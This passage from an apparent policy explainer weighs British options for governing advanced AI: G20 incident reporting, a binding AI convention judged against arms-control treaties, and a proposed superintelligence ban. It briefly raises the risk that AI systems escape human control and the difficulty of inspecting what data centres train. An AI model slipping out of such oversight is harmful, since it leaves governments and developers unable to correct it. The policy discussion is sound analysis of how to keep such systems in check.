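The G20 works by consensus and cannot make law, but it has led to regulation before. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board and endorsed tougher capital rules for banks, which most members then wrote into their own laws. More than 15 years after the crisis, some of those rules had still not taken effect in Britain. Bank regulators also had decades of practice at measuring capital, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is under control.

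This precedent suggests that Britain can pursue both an international agreement and a domestic law. If the G20 agreed on compulsory incident reporting, Britain would have to pass a law to put it into effect. Drafting that law now would save time and give British negotiators a workable text to show other governments. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before the negotiations finish. Waiting for the compact makes most sense for an expensive approval process, where a country acting alone has the most to lose.

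### A binding convention

The Commons committee wants something firmer, a global convention on AI safety. Unlike a G20 statement, it would bind the countries that ratified it.

Britain signed an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, in September 2024. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a peer telling the Lords in February that it would create binding duties on risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies, and asking when Britain would ratify it. Lord Clement-Jones was still pressing the government about the treaty nearly two years after the signing. Even if Britain ratified it, the treaty would do little about loss of control, because it is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves out national defence, and largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

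Supporters of a stronger treaty point to arms control. In a Lords debate in January, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one speaker said over 98% of countries had ratified the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. That is true of the chemical convention, but the main nuclear treaty of that decade, signed in 1987, had only two parties and collapsed in 2019.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the more encouraging precedent, because its inspectorate has overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared. But it took more than a decade to negotiate, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Compliance would also be harder to check for AI. Inspectors can recognise nerve gas when they find it. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but an inspector inside it could not easily tell whether its computers were training a dangerous model or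 serving customers. An AI convention would need methods of checking that nobody has yet used on this scale, and two rival powers would have to let foreigners use them.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill by Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI supports the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said a ban was not the right approach.

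If Christiano and the other pessimists are right, a ban is the only one of these proposals proportionate to the danger. Governments would learn more from testing and reporting about a system that nobody knew how to control, but those measures might not stop anyone from building it.

A British ban by itself would prevent very little, since most frontier training happens elsewhere. It would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which could move the work to California. The law would also have to define what it bans by something measurable, such as a compute threshold or a limit on how much AI research a model may do without supervision, because a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will be better than people at almost everything. Developers would then work right up to the limit, which lawmakers might have set in the wrong place.

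Supporters could reply that British rules have spread before. The speaker in the January debate mentioned the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report on fertility treatment proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. It had been law for about 25 years before any laboratory came close to reaching it, in 2016.

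The 14-day embryo limit was easy to copy because days are simple to count and no country expected to fall behind by respecting it. A limit on superintelligence has no such simple measure, and countries would expect to fall behind by respecting it. American and Chinese developers each fear that the other will get there first, and a British law would not change that. Parliament could instead pass a ban that took effect only once the United States and China had adopted equivalent ones. Britain would give up almost nothing in the meantime, and it would be committed to joining a ban that might work.
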